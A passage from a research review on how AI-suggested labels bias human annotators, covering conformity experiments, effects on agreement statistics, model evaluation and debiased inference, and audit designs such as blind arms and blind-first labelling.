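But sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a participant would score 57% by rejecting them all and 43% by accepting them all. Some of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from a general tendency to reject suggestions. If a model were right nine times out of ten, that tendency could lower their accuracy.

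The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may also differ in other ways that affect accuracy. The result still fits the trust explanation, and *Bias in the Loop* warns that AI researchers who review labels themselves may miss errors because they generally view AI positively.

### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of those where the suggested value came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. On one table, only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion. Recognising that it was correct required knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

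These rates come from only a few tables, and no group worked without suggestions. Participants might have made many of the same mistakes without them, so the 31% measures how often people catch a difficult error, not how strongly the suggestion influenced them.

A similar difference probably exists in moral annotation. A reviewer can notice that a rationale mentions a fact missing from the story, much as participants noticed a wrong digit. Deciding whether a tweet is about sanctity or care is closer to applying the emissions rules, because it requires understanding the categories. Although experts had established the correct value for every emissions table, many moral items have no such answer, so project staff can find out whether a suggestion changed the label but not whether the reviewer undercorrected.

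### Conformity to other people

Psychologists have studied how other people's answers influence judgment since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked participants to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had given an obviously wrong answer. *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023) recounts that participants gave the group's answer in about a third of trials. Most of those who conformed said afterwards that they thought they had misread the task or that they had not wanted to seem different from the group.

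A reviewer working alone has no group to please, although she may worry that the project will penalise workers who disagree with the model. She can still treat the suggestion as evidence that she has overlooked something. If people conform mainly to fit in, studies of groups will overstate how much a suggested label influences a reviewer working alone.

Kundu and Cummins (2013) applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas, which participants judged either privately or among actors. *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports that the participants' judgments moved towards the actors' on both permissible and impermissible actions.

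Bocian and colleagues asked 103 participants, mostly women at a Polish university, to judge whether each of 20 people was mainly good or mainly bad. One description was of a woman who gets a job because her father is friends with the boss. Participants first answered at home. Two weeks later, they answered again in a laboratory, after three actors had each given the opposite of the participant's first answer. Participants changed their judgments 43% of the time.

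In the simple model of adoption, this share would equal *a*, because the group always contradicted the participant's own view. But 0.43 is probably too high an estimate of *a*. The researchers had chosen ambivalent cases, and some people would have changed their minds over two weeks anyway. No group answered alone both times, so we can't tell how many. Even so, 0.43 is below the 0.54 to 0.59 that Krügel and colleagues found for a single sentence of advice about the trolley problem, possibly because Bocian and colleagues' participants had already given their own answer.

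In a second experiment, 138 people faced a group of virtual-reality avatars that they believed were controlled by either people or an AI system. They changed their judgments 28% of the time, and whether they thought people or AI controlled the avatars made no difference. This matches the advice and annotation experiments in which attributing a suggestion to AI had little effect.

### Answers on a screen

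The evidence is mixed on whether people conform when they only read other people's answers. In *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) found that people conform even on moral norms, especially when others have a strong social presence. According to Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, participants conformed when the group answered aloud but not when they read its answers and replied on a computer.

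Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues tested a video call, which falls between these two settings. They had 120 adults judge dilemmas alone or after four actors had given their judgments. In one dilemma, a surgeon learns that a colleague plans to end the life support of a patient in a coma and give the patient's organs to five accident victims. The actors all said it would be unacceptable to stop the colleague. Participants conformed significantly in half of the experimental dilemmas, according to PsyPost's *Shocking study shows how group pressure can be a very dangerous weapon* (2024).

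In other circumstances, written information can be enough to shift people's judgements. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory had 363 people rate decisions in trolley-like dilemmas alone, then again after seeing other people's ratings. Participants tended to move towards the group's ratings.

In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave participants made-up figures on how earlier participants had answered trolley dilemmas. Participants conformed strongly when the supposed majority refused on principle to sacrifice one person, but very little when it favoured the sacrifice because more people would survive. One possible reason is that endorsing such sacrifices may make people appear less trustworthy. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*,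 note that the study recorded judgments only after participants had seen the figures, so they designed a test that also recorded judgments beforehand.

Concern for reputation doesn't seem to explain why ChatGPT's advice influenced people. If it did, the advice not to push the stranger off the bridge should have had more influence than the advice to push. The opposite is more likely in Krügel and colleagues' data, since most people reject the push without advice.

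*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* concludes that people are less inclined to conform to a group when moral norms are at stake. So we shouldn't assume that a suggested label influences a reviewer's moral verdict as much as it influences their judgment of a conversation's topic.

### Relief from a hard choice

Krügel and colleagues instead favour the view that people find it distressing to choose when every option in a moral dilemma is bad, so they welcome any advice that settles the matter. This would explain why participants followed ChatGPT about as readily as they followed a moral advisor, and why removing the arguments made no clear difference.

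Relief differs from saving effort because the burden is making the choice, not recording it. Making "accept" and "reject" equally easy to click would not remove that burden. An option to answer "I can't decide" might, but Krügel and colleagues required participants to choose. They also inferred relief from the pattern of results rather than measuring distress.

If this explanation is right, advice should have more influence on harder dilemmas. Ikeda's results fit this, since advice changed verdicts only on the switch dilemma, where opinion was evenly divided. Most people usually agree about the bridge dilemma, so the large effects Krügel and colleagues found there fit only if participants still found it distressing.

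Routine annotation rarely involves this kind of distress, but reviewers may still feel relieved to be given an answer. Islam and Goldwasser's volunteers reported being over 60% less exhausted after batches with explanations than after batches without.

People may also find reasons for a verdict after they have adopted it. In Krügel and colleagues' follow-up experiment, participants rated the advice and its source from 0 to 6 after giving their verdicts. These were the average ratings from people who had followed advice with an argument:

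| Stated source | Moral authority of the source | Plausibility of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| Moral advisor | 3.19 | 3.79 |

Because the advice was identical, Krügel and colleagues conclude that people who had followed ChatGPT justified doing so to themselves afterwards. They gave its argument more credit because they could not easily appeal to a chatbot's moral authority.

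Another explanation is that people follow a chatbot only if they find its argument convincing, but follow a moral advisor more readily. Participants who saw an argument rated its plausibility 3.95 on average when it came from ChatGPT and 3.76 when it came from the moral advisor. These averages imply that people who rejected the advice rated ChatGPT's argument about 3 and the advisor's about 3.7. People who followed ChatGPT's advice therefore found its argument clearly more plausible than those who rejected it, while the two groups rated the advisor's argument almost the same.

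Participants gave these ratings after their verdicts, so the ratings fit both accounts. Adding an argument made ChatGPT's advice seem more plausible but did not lead more people to follow it, which favours Krügel and colleagues' account. If people had followed the advice because they found it plausible, more of them should have followed it when it came with an argument.

### Why rationales might matter in one study and not in another

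Studies conflict on whether reviewers accept suggestions because the accompanying arguments persuade them. Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument to advice on trolley dilemmas did not make it more influential, while Islam and Goldwasser's annotators accepted far more morality frames with explanations than without. Krügel and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, though only about trolley dilemmas, because they randomly assigned people to see the same advice with or without an argument. Islam and Goldwasser don't describe any random assignment, and their annotators may have accepted fewer labels without explanations partly because those labels were worse.

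If both results are correct, the difference between them could come from the tasks. Participants already knew from the trolley dilemma that one person would die and five would live, so an argument could add little.

A morality frame needs more explanation. In one of Islam and Goldwasser's examples, a Twitter user criticises President Biden's handling of vaccine mandates and asks why "we" can't have a president who stands up. GPT-4o labelled Biden as the negative actor and "Americans (implied)" as the negative target. A reviewer who saw only the label might reject it because the tweet does not name the target. The explanation identifies Americans as the people affected by Biden's failure to act, and after reading it she may accept the whole frame.

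The studies also asked different questions. Krügel and colleagues asked participants what the right thing to do was, while Islam and Goldwasser asked whether a given answer was correct. A rationale can make an answer seem acceptable without making it the one a person would choose. Krügel and colleagues' results support this, since adding an argument raised the advice's plausibility ratings but hardly changed participants' verdicts. If their participants had instead marked the advice as "reasonable" or "unreasonable", the argument might well have increased the acceptance rate.

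Explanations can also help reviewers reject a label. Islam and Goldwasser's annotators said that even inaccurate explanations helped them make the right corrections, and the claim about protecting troops' health in the Pentagon example shows how this could happen. But *Bias in the Loop* cites a study by Spitzer and colleagues (2024) in which misleading explanations reduced people's performance even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

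Showing the model's rationale is most likely to increase acceptance when the label is unfamiliar and reviewers only have to say whether it is correct. For a simple verdict such as "wrong", the label alone may influence them just as much. In that case, leaving out the rationale would do little to make their judgment more independent, and they would lose the chance to spot a bad reason.

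## What suggested labels do to agreement, majority votes and model scores

Projects rarely use an annotator's label on its own. They count it towards a majority, compare it with other annotators' labels, score models against it or use it to estimate what people think. The simple model of adoption shows how much a suggestion affects each of these results. In that model, "Suggested: wrong" raises the share who answer "wrong" from p to a + (1 − a)p.

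### Majority votes

Suppose p = 0.4 and a = 0.3. The suggestion "wrong" raises individual support for that verdict from 40% to 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). The chance that at least three of five annotators answer "wrong" rises by more, from about 32% to 65%. Larger panels widen the gap:

| Number of annotators | Majority for "wrong" without suggestions | Majority for "wrong" after "Suggested: wrong" |
|---|---|---|
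| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 5 | 32% | 65% |
| 25 | 15% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 95% |

Adding annotators cancels out individual errors, because these go in both directions, but not the effect of a suggestion that moves everyone the same way. With a very large panel, we can measure precisely how people answer when they see the suggestion. In this example, the majority answer is the opposite of what it would be without the suggestion.

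The suggestion reverses the verdict of a large panel whenever it lifts support above one half, which requires

a > (0.5 − p) / (1 − p)

If 40% of annotators would have said "wrong" anyway, a suggested label of "wrong" wins the majority when more than 17% of the others adopt it. If only 20% would have said "wrong", more than 38% of the others have to adopt it. An adoption rate above 50% is enough for any item, and Krügel and colleagues' one-sentence trolley advice exceeded that. But annotators may adopt a suggestion less readily when it contradicts nearly everyone's view, as Ikeda's participants did on the bridge dilemma.

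These figures assume that each annotator decides separately whether to adopt the suggestion. A rationale might instead persuade all five annotators or none of them. The chance of a majority for "wrong" would then be 52% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.317). Adding annotators would reduce this error, but even a very large panel would return a majority for "wrong" on 30% of such items.

### Agreement between annotators

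A shared suggestion can produce agreement where annotators have no common opinion at all. Suppose half the suggestions are "wrong" and half "not wrong", and annotators who judge for themselves might as well be tossing a fair coin. Two annotators both adopt the suggestion with probability a², and then they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is tossing a coin, and they agree half the time:

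observed agreement = a² + (1 − a²)/2 = (1 + a²)/2

Each annotator uses the two labels equally often, so chance agreement is 1/2. Cohen's kappa is then

kappa = ((1 + a²)/2 − 1/2) / (1/2) = a²

If a = 0.7, annotators agree on 74.5% of items and kappa is 0.49. The unaided students in Beck and colleagues' experiment reached almost the same kappa, 0.48, by reading the tweets.

A kappa of 0.49 can also reflect real consensus. If 85% of annotators favour the same label on each item, and "wrong" is the more popular label on half of the items, two blind annotators again agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Kappa is therefore the same whether annotators agree because they share an opinion or because they saw the same suggested labels.

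Giving several annotators the same suggestions can raise or lower their agreement, depending on what the model suggests. Schroeder and colleagues write that it "inherently increases" agreement, which holds in the coin-toss example but not in every case. For the items on which 85% favour one label, with a = 0.3, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.62 if every suggestion matches the popular label. If only half of them match, kappa falls to 0.33, because the suggestions lead some annotators away from a view they would have shared.

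Between these values, if 77% of the suggestions match the popular label, kappa stays at 0.49 and the suggestions seem to have no effect. Yet on the other 23% of items, support for the popular label drops from 85% to about 60%.

Many projects report high agreement as a sign of quality. Schroeder and colleagues argue that, when a model suggests labels, this makes sense only if the researchers are confident that its suggestions are more correct than people's own judgments. They add that this is hard to verify for subjective tasks.

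### Scoring a model against labels it suggested

Projects often use human-reviewed labels to test how well a model judges. If the reviewers saw that model's own answers, the test favours it, because its measured accuracy is then simply the acceptance rate, with blind accuracy in place of p:

measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) × blind accuracy

A model that agrees with blind annotators 60% of the time therefore scores 80% when a = 0.5 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6). The suggestions remove a fraction a of the model's apparent errors.

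Majority labels can inflate the score further. Suppose a model's answer to each contested item is one that 40% of people would choose. In panels of five blind annotators, the majority would agree with the model on 32% of the items. With a = 0.3, the majority would agree with it on 65% if the panels saw its suggestions, so its score would double without any change in its answers.

The rise in F1 scores that Schroeder and colleagues measured can be explained the same way. A label's F1 score is twice the number of items that both the model and people give that label, divided by the number the model gives it plus the number people give it. If GPT-4 suggested "basing decisions on data" 18 times, and all four blind labels matched a suggestion, its score against the blind labels would be 2 × 4/(18 + 4) = 0.36. Against the 19 assisted labels, 15 of which matched a suggestion, it would be 2 × 15/(18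 + 19) = 0.81.

A comparison between two models is also unfair if reviewers saw suggestions from only one of them. The other gains only where the two models agree:

rival's measured accuracy = a × (share of items on which the models agree) + (1 − a) × (rival's blind accuracy)

A better rival might have a blind accuracy of 70% and agree with the first model on 70% of items. With a = 0.5, the rival still scores 70%, but the first model's score rises from 60% to 80%.

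The best direct evidence for this pattern comes from grammatical rather than moral annotation. Berzak and colleagues' experiment with parsers used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Five trained students produced three sets of reference annotations. For one set, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For the other two, students reviewed the output of a parser, Turbo for one set and RBG for the other, without knowing its source. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser found both the correct grammatical relation and the word it relates to.

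| Reference annotations | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person, then reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, reviewed | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, reviewed | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the human standard, but each beat the other on annotations that started from its own output. The gains imply a = 0.39 for Turbo's output and 0.32 for RBG's. Since the parsers agreed on 87.3% of words, the formula for the other parser's score predicts 84.1 for RBG on annotations that started from Turbo's output and 83.9 for Turbo on those that started from RBG's, both within a point of the measured scores.

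The machine-based annotations were also somewhat worse. Where they differed from the human-based ones, a student who had not worked on the sentence preferred the human version 57% to 64% of the time. This preference was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice and a reviewer had approved it, so mistakes that models share may be the hardest for people to recognise.

These experienced annotators had detailed rules and still kept enough of the parsers' choices to change the ranking. Moral annotators have fewer rules to rely on. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with the blind majorities, so labels made with one model's help would probably raise other models' scores too.

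### Estimating opinion from a corrected sample

Researchers could use a model to cheaply label 10,000 stories and estimate what share people would judge to involve wrongdoing, but the model's errors would distort the estimate. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) warn that this bias can be substantial even when a model is more than 90% accurate, because its errors are often related to the things researchers want to compare.

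Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses people to correct the model. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the researchers subtract the model's average error on the sample:

estimate = model's rate on all items − (model's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

If the model calls 60% of stories wrong and blind annotators call 40% wrong, the correction is 20 percentage points and the estimate is 40%. If the people labelling the sample see the model's labels and half of them adopt its answer (a = 0.5), they call 50% of stories wrong. The correction then shrinks to 10 points and the estimate rises to 50%.

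In general, assisted labels multiply the correction by 1 − a, so the estimate lies a fraction a of the way from people's own view to the model's. If a = 1, the method makes no correction.

The assisted estimate also looks more precise. The width of its confidence interval depends mainly on how much the model's and people's labels differ in the sample, and suggestions reduce those differences. Suppose people label 500 stories, and the only disagreements are over stories that only the model labels "wrong". With blind labels, the 95% interval is 40% ± 3.6 points, compared with ± 4.3 points if the researchers ignored the model's labels. With assisted labels, it is 50% ± 2.8 points, which excludes the correct value of 40%.

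This is consistent with Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof that their intervals are valid however bad the model is, because the proof assumes that the sample has gold-standard labels, which here would mean blind ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar proof for evaluations in which one model grades another's answers, and also assumes that the labels in the correction sample are true.

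*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the analysis. A model trained on the sample's own labels would look more accurate on that sample than it is. In a hybrid pipeline, the model's answers influence the human labels instead, which also hides the model's errors.

Suggestions can also create differences between groups. For example, people without suggestions might call 40% of stories wrong whether the writer was young or old, while the model labels 60% of young writers' stories and 40% of old writers' stories wrong. With a = 0.5, people who see the suggestions would call 50% of young writers' stories and 40% of old writers' stories wrong. A researcher would wrongly conclude that people judge young writers more harshly, when the difference comes from the model.

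Statisticians have begun to address flawed correction samples. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a related method called design-based supervised learning. On average, both came closer to a reference result than an analysis of a few expert labels alone did. But the benchmark assumed that the expert labels were correct, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

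Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, drop that assumption. They point out that a correction based on one annotator's labels, or on a majority vote, "inherits the human bias". Their method adds a third tier of labels:

- A model scores every item.
- Two people label a random sample of the items.
- An expert or adjudicator decides a random subset of that sample.

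The adjudicated cases show how the ordinary human labels err, and the corrected labels then show how the model errs. In simulations and tests partly based on Wikipedia comments, this two-step correction reduced the estimates' typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the ordinary labels were informative.

For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the correct label as the one the adjudication procedure would produce. The method could therefore correct for the influence of suggestions on annotators if adjudicators decide without seeing the model's answer. If they do see it, the method will accurately estimate the adjudicated label, but the model will have influenced that label too.

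Egami and Shin avoid gold-standard labels by combining three or more imperfect ones. Each source can make its own mistakes, but the mistakes must be unrelated once the analysis accounts for the true label and for measured features of the item, such as text difficulty. Three annotators who saw the same suggestion would break this condition, unless the analysis also accounted for the suggestion.

### When more reviews make a wrong label look certain

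A project might collect reviews of a doubtful label one at a time and stop once confidence in the label is high enough. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show how this can fail when reviewers share a bias. They distinguish two ways to continue: asking another reviewer whether the current label is right ("inspect"), or getting a new label and comparing it with the current one ("relabel").

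Their mathematical model assumes that every item has a correct label. For a moral item, we can use the verdict that most people would give without seeing a suggestion. In the earlier example, 60% would say "not wrong", the model suggests "wrong", and a = 0.3, so each reviewer accepts the suggestion with probability 0.58.

Suppose the project knows that blind annotators choose the majority verdict 60% of the time, and treats the reviews as independent. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds in favour of the label by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each rejection divides them by 1.5. A typical result after 100 reviews is 58 acceptances and 42 rejections, or 16 more acceptances than rejections. Starting from even odds, the project would be 99.8% confident (odds of 1.5¹⁶, or about 657 to 1) in "wrong", a label that most people would reject.

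Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if reviewers' shared bias outweighs their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, and the project ignores that bias, the project's confidence in a wrong label approaches 100% as the number of inspections grows.

Accounting for the bias prevents false certainty but may not reveal whether the label is right. With a = 1/3, reviewers would accept a wrong suggestion 60% of the time, as often as uninfluenced reviewers would accept a right one. More reviews therefore can't help a project distinguish a right label from a wrong one that biased reviewers accepted. If the project began with a 70% probability that the label was right and a 40% probability that the bias was present, its confidence in the label would settle at 78%.

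A new label can break the deadlock, provided the bias affects relabelling differently from inspection. But whoever produces the new label may have seen the same misleading information as whoever inspected the old one. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the system had to check the claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The initial label, "refuted", was right. The model that inspected this label and the one that produced a new label had both read a background note that gave the date as September 22, and both accepted the claim. A third model, which had not seen the note, looked up the evidence and restored the correct label.

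The reviewers in these experiments were language models, so the results don't measure how people would behave. In the main test, on 40 factual claims, Yang and colleagues' method made no errors and a version that treated reviews as independent made one, which is too small a difference to show an advantage. The problem is clearer on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, where later judgments supported wrong initial choices 68.5% of the time and right ones 68.8% of the time, so a supporting review carried almost no information about whether the initial choice was right.

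Annotators who tick "correct" beside a suggested verdict in a moral dataset are inspecting the label rather than usefully relabelling the item, which requires a verdict from someone who has not seen the suggestion.

### Minority views

Suggestions that match the majority opinion can remove dissent from a dataset. Suppose 20% of annotators would disagree with the majority about an item, and the model suggests the majority's verdict. With a = 0.5, the share who disagree falls to 10%. The chance that a panel of five is unanimous rises from 33% to 59%, so a project that keeps only items with high agreement would count many more items as clear-cut.

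If the model suggests the minority label instead, support for that label rises from 20% to 60% and it becomes the majority label. Suggestions thus increase support for whichever view the model proposes, whether or not most annotators already held it. In either case, they shrink differences between groups. If 70% of one group and 30% of another would call an action wrong, and both groups are equally open to suggestion, the 40-point gap shrinks to 40 × (1 − a) points, or 20 points when a = 0.5.

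Schroeder and colleagues found a rise in unanimous labels in their experiment, which directly supports part of this, and they expect suggestions to reduce variation in other projects too. They also asked annotators about their race, gender and political orientation, but their main results pool all annotators and so don't show whose views changed.

There is weaker evidence that models favour the views of dominant social groups. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) compared labels from three models with those of individual annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed slightly more with some groups than others, but the favoured group varied by dataset. For example, they agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and more with non-white annotators in one of the two toxicity datasets.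 Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

That study compared models with people who had not seen the models' labels, so it doesn't test what happens to dissent once annotators see a suggestion. It also used broad categories, such as white and non-white, and people who hold an unusual moral view may be spread across all of them.

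Brown and colleagues found that disagreement among annotators was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them. This is partly unavoidable, since when annotators split 60 to 40 on an item, a single label can match at most 60% of them.

Majority voting discards minority answers even without suggestions, but a project can still recover those answers if it keeps the individual labels. If annotators adopted a suggestion instead of recording their own view, that view is missing from the individual labels too.

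### Training later models on assisted labels

*Bias in the Loop* describes a cycle in which people and AI systems together produce datasets, those datasets train future systems, and those systems then influence people's decisions. This cycle is a reason to take suggestion effects seriously, but the experiment with emissions tables did not train a model on the resulting labels.

Beck and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reusing labels, because they trained their updated model on labels from students who had already seen suggestions. To isolate that effect, a study would also need a model trained on labels that annotators gave the same items without seeing suggestions.

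The simple model gives an idea of what to look for, though this example is arithmetic, not evidence. Suppose a model calls 60% of actions wrong, people on their own would call 40% wrong, and a = 0.5. People who see the model's suggestions would then call 50% wrong. If a new model learns that rate and suggests labels for the next dataset, they would call 45% wrong, and 42.5% the round after. The gap from the unassisted 40% halves each round, so the cycle gradually corrects the original bias.

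The gap between the model and people doesn't disappear if every new model adds a bias of its own. Suppose training always produces a model whose rate is b points above that of its labels, and assisted labels carry over a share a of the previous model's gap. With repeated training on assisted labels, the gap settles at b/(1 − a). If b = 5, a model trained on blind labels would be 5 points too harsh, while repeated training on assisted labels would make it 10 points too harsh if a = 0.5 and 25 points if a = 0.8. The gap could grow further if people's own standards shifted towards the model's, as the lasting effects of chatbot conversations suggest they might.

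Majority labels can preserve errors even if training adds no bias. With a = 0.3 and a large panel, "Suggested: wrong" produces a majority for "wrong" whenever more than 29% of people would have chosen "wrong" without a suggestion. "Suggested: not wrong" produces a majority for "not wrong" whenever that share is below 71%. Between those limits, the majority matches whichever label the model suggested. A new model trained on these labels will suggest them again, and the next panel will confirm them.

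## Measuring and reducing the influence of suggestions

To measure how much suggestions changed its labels, a project needs some judgments made under different conditions, which four designs can supply. As before, a is the probability that an annotator adopts a suggestion regardless of her own view, and p is the probability that she would have chosen the suggested label without seeing the suggestion.

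| Design | What it estimates | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised blind arm | p, and the change in the labels, a(1 − p) | Some annotators work without the help that suggestions give |
| Randomly opposed suggestions | a | Labels that the project can't release |
| Blind label first, suggestion second | p, and how often people switch after committing themselves | Two answers per item |
| Blind audit of a random subset | How far the released labels differ from blind ones | Extra annotators once the main work is done |

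### A randomised blind arm

The project randomly assigns annotators to one of two groups. The assisted group sees the model's suggestions, and the blind arm labels the same items without them. Suppose the model suggests "wrong" for a set of stories like the one about the salesperson. The blind arm answers "wrong" in 80 of 200 judgments (40%), and the assisted group does so in 116 of 200 (58%).

The difference is 18 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200), or 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8 to 28 points. In the simple model of adoption, the difference equals

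[a + (1 − a)p] − p = a(1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p gives a = 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. The 95% interval for a is about 0.15 to 0.43. With 400 judgments, the project team can be confident that its suggestions had an effect, but can't tell whether the effect was modest or large.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 40% to 45%, the project would need about 1,500 judgments in each group. A result of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore weak evidence that annotators judged independently.

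These intervals also assume that the judgments are independent. If ten people in each group give 20 judgments each, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of only 0.05, the interval for the difference widens to about 4 to 32 points. Using more annotators with fewer items each would narrow it.

When the model suggests different labels for different items, the project can count how often answers match the suggestion. In the blind arm, it compares each answer with the suggestion the annotator would have seen. The formula still works if some items are more contested than others, as long as a is the same for all of them. If a varies, the formula gives an average that counts contested items more heavily.

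### Opposed suggestions

Researchers can measure the suggestion effect, a, directly by showing "Suggested: wrong" to a random half of each item's annotators and "Suggested: not wrong" to the other half. If a = 0.30 and p = 0.40, the two groups would answer "wrong" 58% and 28% of the time, a difference of 30 points. With 200 judgments per group, the 95% interval for a would be 0.21 to 0.39. A comparison with a blind arm would need more than twice as many judgments to be as precise.

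Adding a blind arm shows whether annotators adopt one label more readily than the other. Suppose 40% of annotators answer "wrong" with no suggestion, 58% after "Suggested: wrong" and 36% after "Suggested: not wrong". The first suggestion changed 30% of the answers it could have changed (0.18/0.60), and the second changed 10% (0.04/0.40).

Labels collected with randomized suggestions belong in an audit, not in the released dataset. Chance decides which suggestion each annotator sees, so a fraction a of the answers are effectively random. On a story that 90% of people would call wrong, the share of annotators who call it wrong drops to 78% when a = 0.30 (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). Researchers who know a can correct that share, but they can't tell which individual labels are random.

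Opposed suggestions can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. On clear-cut items, one of the two labels will look absurd, and annotators who see several absurd labels may stop trusting the system. The audit would then underestimate *a* for normal work. Using only contested items avoids this, but the result then applies only to those items. If the form includes rationales, someone also has to write equally persuasive ones for both labels. Annotators may also believe that every suggestion is the model's real answer, so the project should tell them afterwards what it did.

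### A blind label before the suggestion

In the third design, each annotator records a label, sees the suggestion and may then revise her answer. Every item gets a blind label, and researchers can see which labels changed. But people tend to stick to an answer they have already given, so the number of revisions understates how much the same suggestion would influence someone who saw it first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw an AI system's answers and confidence scores with the image, and the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

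The radiologists who diagnosed first agreed less often with the AI system, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely revised their diagnoses. They also considered the system less useful. The system was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of the advice they rejected would have helped them. Diagnosing first took no longer overall. The study had 19 people across two groups, so part of the difference may come from who was in each group.

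In one medical study, anchoring was minimal for findings that the researchers classed as critical or life-threatening. If moral annotators also take more care with judgments they think are serious, a value of a measured on minor rudeness may be too high for stories about violence. This is a guess, but a project could test it by reporting a separate value of a for each type of story.

Annotators may be less committed to their first answer if some time passes before they give the second. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants completed every task alone, then saw all the tasks again in random order with AI support. The researchers chose this procedure because people may be less likely to follow the AI's decision if they have just stated their own. People also change their minds for no particular reason, so a project using this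 design needs a comparison group that answers twice without suggestions.

### A blind audit

A project that has already collected its assisted labels can still check a random subset. If it has 10,000 items with five assisted judgments each, it can draw 300 items and ask two new panels of five to label each one blind. This takes 3,000 new judgments, 6% as many as the original 50,000.

Two panels are necessary because even blind panels often disagree with each other. If 60% of people would call an action wrong, two blind panels of five reach the same majority label only 57% of the time. A released label may therefore differ from one blind panel's label by chance. The useful comparison is between how often the released labels match a blind panel and how often the two blind panels match each other.

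Suggestions that favour the popular verdict can raise the first of these rates, so the project should also compare how often each label occurs. New annotators may differ from the original ones in ways unrelated to the suggestions, a problem that random assignment avoids. But an audit needs no changes to the original procedure, and its labels can be used as the blind correction sample required by statistical methods such as prediction-powered inference.

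### Three protocols in use

*WhoSaidIt*, the dataset of speaker attributes, follows the third design. The researchers showed annotators a model's output only after they had made their initial judgments, because earlier studies had found anchoring. One trained annotator labelled the texts in each of 11 languages. A senior expert then audited a random sample of the labels and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stayed.

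That last rule matters because each attribute is a yes/no question, so any label changed during a review of disagreements will then match the model's. The random audits are a partial safeguard, since they can also include items on which the annotator and the model made the same mistake.

Models influenced the dataset in two other ways. GPT-4o looked for patterns in earlier labels, and language experts used its observations to write the annotation guidelines, so annotators who never see a suggestion may still apply definitions based partly on a model's observations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with the earlier labels determined which texts were more likely to be included.

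In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) kept models out of the human judgments more strictly. To study which internal components of language models produce moral verdicts, they needed pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard or in some other way. One moral pair was "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground". Three Claude models had labeled an earlier set of 262 pairs, and an author had reviewed flagged items and a sample of 30.

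For the new set, five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories, the researchers' expectations or any model's results. The researchers told them to work alone and not to use an AI assistant. The annotators chose the better version in each pair and rated how much the difference was a matter of morality, self-interest, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. The researchers had decided in advance to keep a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the intended version and identified the intended kind of standard.

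The researchers eliminated 15 pairs based on the annotators' ratings. These included nine of the 89 pairs they had written as moral, because too few annotators saw morality as the main standard in them. If the form had shown the label "moral" and asked whether it was correct, annotators might well have accepted some of these nine.

Without suggested labels, annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.977 on which version was better, almost the same as the 0.979 that Islam and Goldwasser obtained with suggested labels on the screen. Agreement can therefore be very high without suggestions when the answer is obvious. The same annotators had an alpha of only 0.335 on how much worse the worse version was. Annotators may also ignore an instruction not to use AI, which is a growing problem for any project that collects blind labels online.

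*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that helps medical experts judge whether the design of a clinical trial could have biased its results. Experts assessed 245 trial reports by hand and another 276 with GPT-3.5's answers and explanations visible throughout. They kept 57.6% of the answers and 71.3% of the explanations.

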